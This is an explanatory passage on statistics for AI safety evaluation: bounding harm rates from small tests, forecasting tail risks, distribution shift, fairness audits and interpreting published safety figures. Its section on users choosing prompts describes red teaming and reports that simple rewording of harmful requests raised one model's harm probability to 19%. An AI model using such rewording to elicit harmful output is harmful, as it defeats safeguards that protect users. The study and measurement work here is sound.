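To limit a statistic over many answers, such as the rate of harmful ones, a developer first has to measure it, usually on a few thousand prompts before release. After release, the model answers far more prompts than it was tested on, and the mix of prompts changes. Some users also choose their prompts to get a harmful answer. Each of these differences weakens the guarantee that the measured rate provides.

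### Test size and volume

If a model's true harm rate is 0.1%, the probability that 3,000 independent tests produce no harmful responses is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which uses δ where the two-sided formula uses δ/2. In general, n tests with no harmful responses support a limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

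A harm rate just below 0.1% still permits almost a million harmful responses in a billion, and a rate of one in a million permits about 1,000. The test can barely distinguish a model with the lower rate from a perfectly safe one, because the former passes 99.7% of the time and the latter always passes. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million test responses, none of them harmful, and a person or a model has to judge each one.

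A harm rate that reassures a user can still alarm a developer, because the developer serves far more responses than any one user receives. If the rate is one harmful response in a million, a user who receives 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful one, provided their prompts are typical. A developer who serves a billion responses can be practically certain that some will be harmful.

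### Forecasting from small tests

A test can show how close a model comes to causing harm even if none of its responses is harmful, because a prompt's harm probability, q(x), can be small without being zero. Jones and colleagues use this to forecast the highest q in a large deployment from a small test. They assume that the highest values of q follow a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest q by the same factor.

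Suppose the riskiest 1% of test prompts have a q of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have a q of at least 10^−4. Making the group ten times smaller shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. If the pattern continues, two more tenfold reductions shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest 0.001% should have a q of at least 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about one prompt that risky. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest test prompts instead of using two points.

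Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly forecast the probability that a model writes one particular harmful text. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were within that range. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the test prompts.

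A factor of ten matters a great deal in a release decision, because a forecast of 1.7% could then mean anything from 0.17% to 17%. The method also depends on risk rising gradually from one prompt to the next. A test of 100 randomly drawn prompts has a 37% chance of missing all ten of model V's bad prompts. Every measured q is then zero, so there is nothing to extrapolate from.

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They then weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled responses are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000.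 Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful responses. In their experiments, the method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor often can't use it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviors using only a model's responses. The method works in stages. For example, it can find the tenth of prompts with the most extreme responses, generate more prompts like those, and take the most extreme tenth again. Four such stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. The researchers applied the method to responses that are far too long or repetitive, which waste computing power, and made estimates with as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially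 with the prompt distribution, so the researchers treat such a probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. They warn against using their figures to estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

### When the prompts change

A harm rate can change after release even if the model doesn't. Let P(x) be the share of prompt x in testing and P′(x) its share in use. If each prompt keeps the same harm probability q(x), then

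rate in use − rate in testing = Σ (P′(x) − P(x)) q(x).

Prompts that became rarer contribute zero or less to this sum. Prompts that became more common contribute at most P′(x) − P(x) each, because q(x) is at most 1. Those increases add up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, so the harm rate can rise by at most that distance.

Model V reaches this limit. Suppose its ten bad prompts grow from 1% of traffic to 6%, while every other prompt's share shrinks. The total variation distance is 0.05, and the harm rate rises by exactly five percentage points, from 1% to 6%. Model U's rate stays at 1% whatever people ask. A test that takes one response per prompt can't distinguish U from V, so it can't show how sensitive a measured rate is to a change in traffic.

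The bound is weak for rare harms. If the measured rate is 0.1% and the shift is 0.05, the rate after deployment could be as high as 5.1%. To guarantee that the rate at most doubles, the developer would have to know that the shift is no more than 0.001. Estimating such a small shift is very hard when most prompts are unique. Two samples of long prompts may have no prompt in common even if they come from the same distribution, and comparing them word for word would then give an estimated shift of 1.

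Other assumptions give more useful limits. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the harm rate can't grow by more than a factor of k, because each term P′(x)q(x) is at most kP(x)q(x). With k = 3, a rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.3%. If q satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues applies with old and new traffic as the two groups, so the rate changes by at most the earthmover distance between them.

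A developer can also try to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to thedailypac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or 6.7. Some estimates were off by as much as a factor of ten. The simulation can't include new requests that people make because a new model is available, and Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when a behavior is very rare.

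### Audits of the worst nearby distribution

An auditor who doesn't know how a population will change can calculate the worst result over all distributions within a chosen distance of the test data. This set of distributions is called a Wasserstein ball. Such audits exist for both group and individual fairness.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) applies the idea to gaps between groups, such as a difference in acceptance rates. In its audit, a shift can change people's features but not their group or their true outcome. The shift affects the gap only when it moves someone across the classifier's decision boundary. The algorithm therefore calculates how far each person is from the boundary and uses the allowed distance where it widens the gap most.

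Small groups are especially vulnerable because a few changed decisions have a large effect on their rates. If a shift can move each person by at most r, the worst gap is at most

measured gap + (share of people within r of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

If the measured gap is 2 percentage points, 1% of people are within r of the boundary, and the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, the gap could reach 12 points. The possible increase also depends on how far people are from the boundary. With the ordinary earthmover distance, it is at most proportional to the radius if everyone is at least some fixed distance from the boundary. If people's features extend all the way to the boundary, the increase is roughly proportional to the square root of the radius when the radius is small, so making the radius 100 times smaller makes the increase only about ten times smaller.

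Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the worst-case gap over the ball around a sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population. The amount of data needed depends partly on the number of parameters in the classifier, which runs to billions for a large language model. They tested the audit on home equity loan data by training 10,000 classifiers on random samples of 1,000 people. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case gap was usually above the gap in the full dataset, as intended. This shows that the audit protects against sampling error, but not how well it predicts a real change in the population, because the samples came from the same dataset they were compared with.

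Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) tested real changes in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*. They argue that requiring individual fairness for every conceivable input covers people who will never apply, such as a three-year-old billionaire seeking a small business loan. For each person x, let I(x) be the largest difference between a network's prediction for x and its prediction for anyone similar to x. A network has distributional individual fairness if the average of I(x) is at most ε for every distribution in the ball.

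Despite its name, this is a limit on an average, so a few people can still have large violations.

To certify a limit, Wicker and colleagues enclose all the people similar to x in a box and calculate a range that must contain the network's predictions for everyone in the box. They allow for shifts by enlarging the boxes, dividing the allowed distance among them to make the average range as wide as possible. The table gives the certified limits for networks trained on US census data. The plain networks' only fairness measure is to ignore gender. Predictions run from 0 to 1, so any network would meet a limit of 1.

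| Prediction | Accuracy, plain | Limit, plain | Accuracy, strictest training | Limit, strictest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

The strictest training made the guarantee meaningful but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points. Wicker and colleagues then trained networks on data from California and tested them on people in other states. They chose the radius from measured distances between the states' populations, such as 0.15 for employment and 0.4 for health insurance. The certified limits were higher than the violations observed in other states but reasonably close to them, especially for networks trained for this kind of fairness.

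An auditor could in principle do the same for harm, by drawing a ball around the test prompts and reporting the worst average harm rate inside it. The auditor would need a distance between prompts under which q changes slowly. The networks in the table are also small, with only two layers of 256 neurons. Choosing the radius would be harder too, because last month's traffic is a poor guide to what people will send after someone publishes a new jailbreak, whereas differences between known states plausibly indicate how a new state will differ.

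### When users choose their prompts

Someone who finds a prompt that produces the harmful answer they want can send that prompt every time. For this user, the relevant number is the highest q(x) among the prompts they can find, which the average hardly limits. By the ε/δ bound, an average of one in 100,000 sets no limit on q(x) for a prompt that makes up one in a million of the test prompts.

Developers therefore also search directly for bad prompts, a practice called red teaming. Finding a prompt with a 30% probability of harm proves that the worst prompt is at least that bad, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the worst prompt is safe, since a better searcher might succeed. Search results can't serve as a harm rate either, because the searcher deliberately looks where failures are common. Jones and colleagues add that a search may turn up failures too rare ever to occur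 in practice.

Ordinary rewording can matter as much as deliberate searching. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat safeguards. This often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the small open-weight model Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### What published rates mean for one user

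OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that the first rate amounts to 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

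These figures measure how often such conversations occur. The risk to a user in one of them depends on how often the model responds badly. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of its responses met the company's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million wouldn't show how many people receive a bad response. For real traffic, it estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less frequent, but it gives no absolute rate. The rate might have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 42,000 responses a week would fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

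A person in crisis needs to know the failure rate in conversations like their own. An average over all messages can hide it. A model that responded badly to every message with signs of suicidal thoughts, and well to every other message, would have an overall failure rate of 0.05%. The rate can also vary among such conversations. OpenAI reports more than 95% reliability in long conversations that it selected because failure was likely, but someone who has been writing for hours can't tell from this whether their conversation is one of the exceptions. Experts also sometimes disagree on what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

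The measured frequency of a rare event also depends heavily on the detector. Suppose 50 in 100,000 messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. It would flag about 50 messages with these signs and about 1,000 without them, so counting flags would give a rate of 1.05% instead of 0.05%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A measured harm rate has the same weakness whenever the judge's error rate is higher than the true harm rate.

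Someone who relies on a model repeatedly also needs it to be consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, in families of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%. Some decline is unavoidable, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all correct only 88.5% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

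The exam measures correctness, not safety. Its scores aren't error rates for everyday use, because its creators built it from prompts that at least one model had failed. But the chance that every response is safe falls with repeated use in the same way.

### The case for rates

A developer can measure a harm rate with only a random sample of prompts and a way to judge the responses, whereas nobody can measure the harm probability of the worst prompt, because nobody knows which prompt it is. An outside auditor can draw a fresh sample to check the developer's figure. After release, the developer can keep measuring on real traffic, where samples can be much larger. With a random sample of a million responses, the developer can measure a rate of 0.01% to within about 0.002 percentage points, apart from errors by the judge.

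Rates also help people choose between models that a stricter standard wouldn't distinguish. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, 10,000 times each. Every model gave at least one harmful response, so all five would fail a standard of zero harm. But the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response ranged from 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

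Comparing two low harm rates takes many tests, but a manageable number. A tester needs about 47,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level. Choosing the better model would prevent about 500,000 harmful responses per billion. Even knowing the direction of change helps in deciding whether to replace an old model, and OpenAI's simulated deployments predicted it correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

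Deciding whether to change a system usually means weighing one kind of mistake against another, and rates let people compare how often each occurs. Suppose a new filter would lower the harm rate from 0.02% to 0.01% but also block 0.1% of harmless responses. Over a billion responses, it would prevent 100,000 harmful ones and block about a million harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and how much people need the blocked answers. A developer, a hospital or a regulator can use these numbers to discuss that choice, even though none of them can tell an individual user which responses will be harmful.
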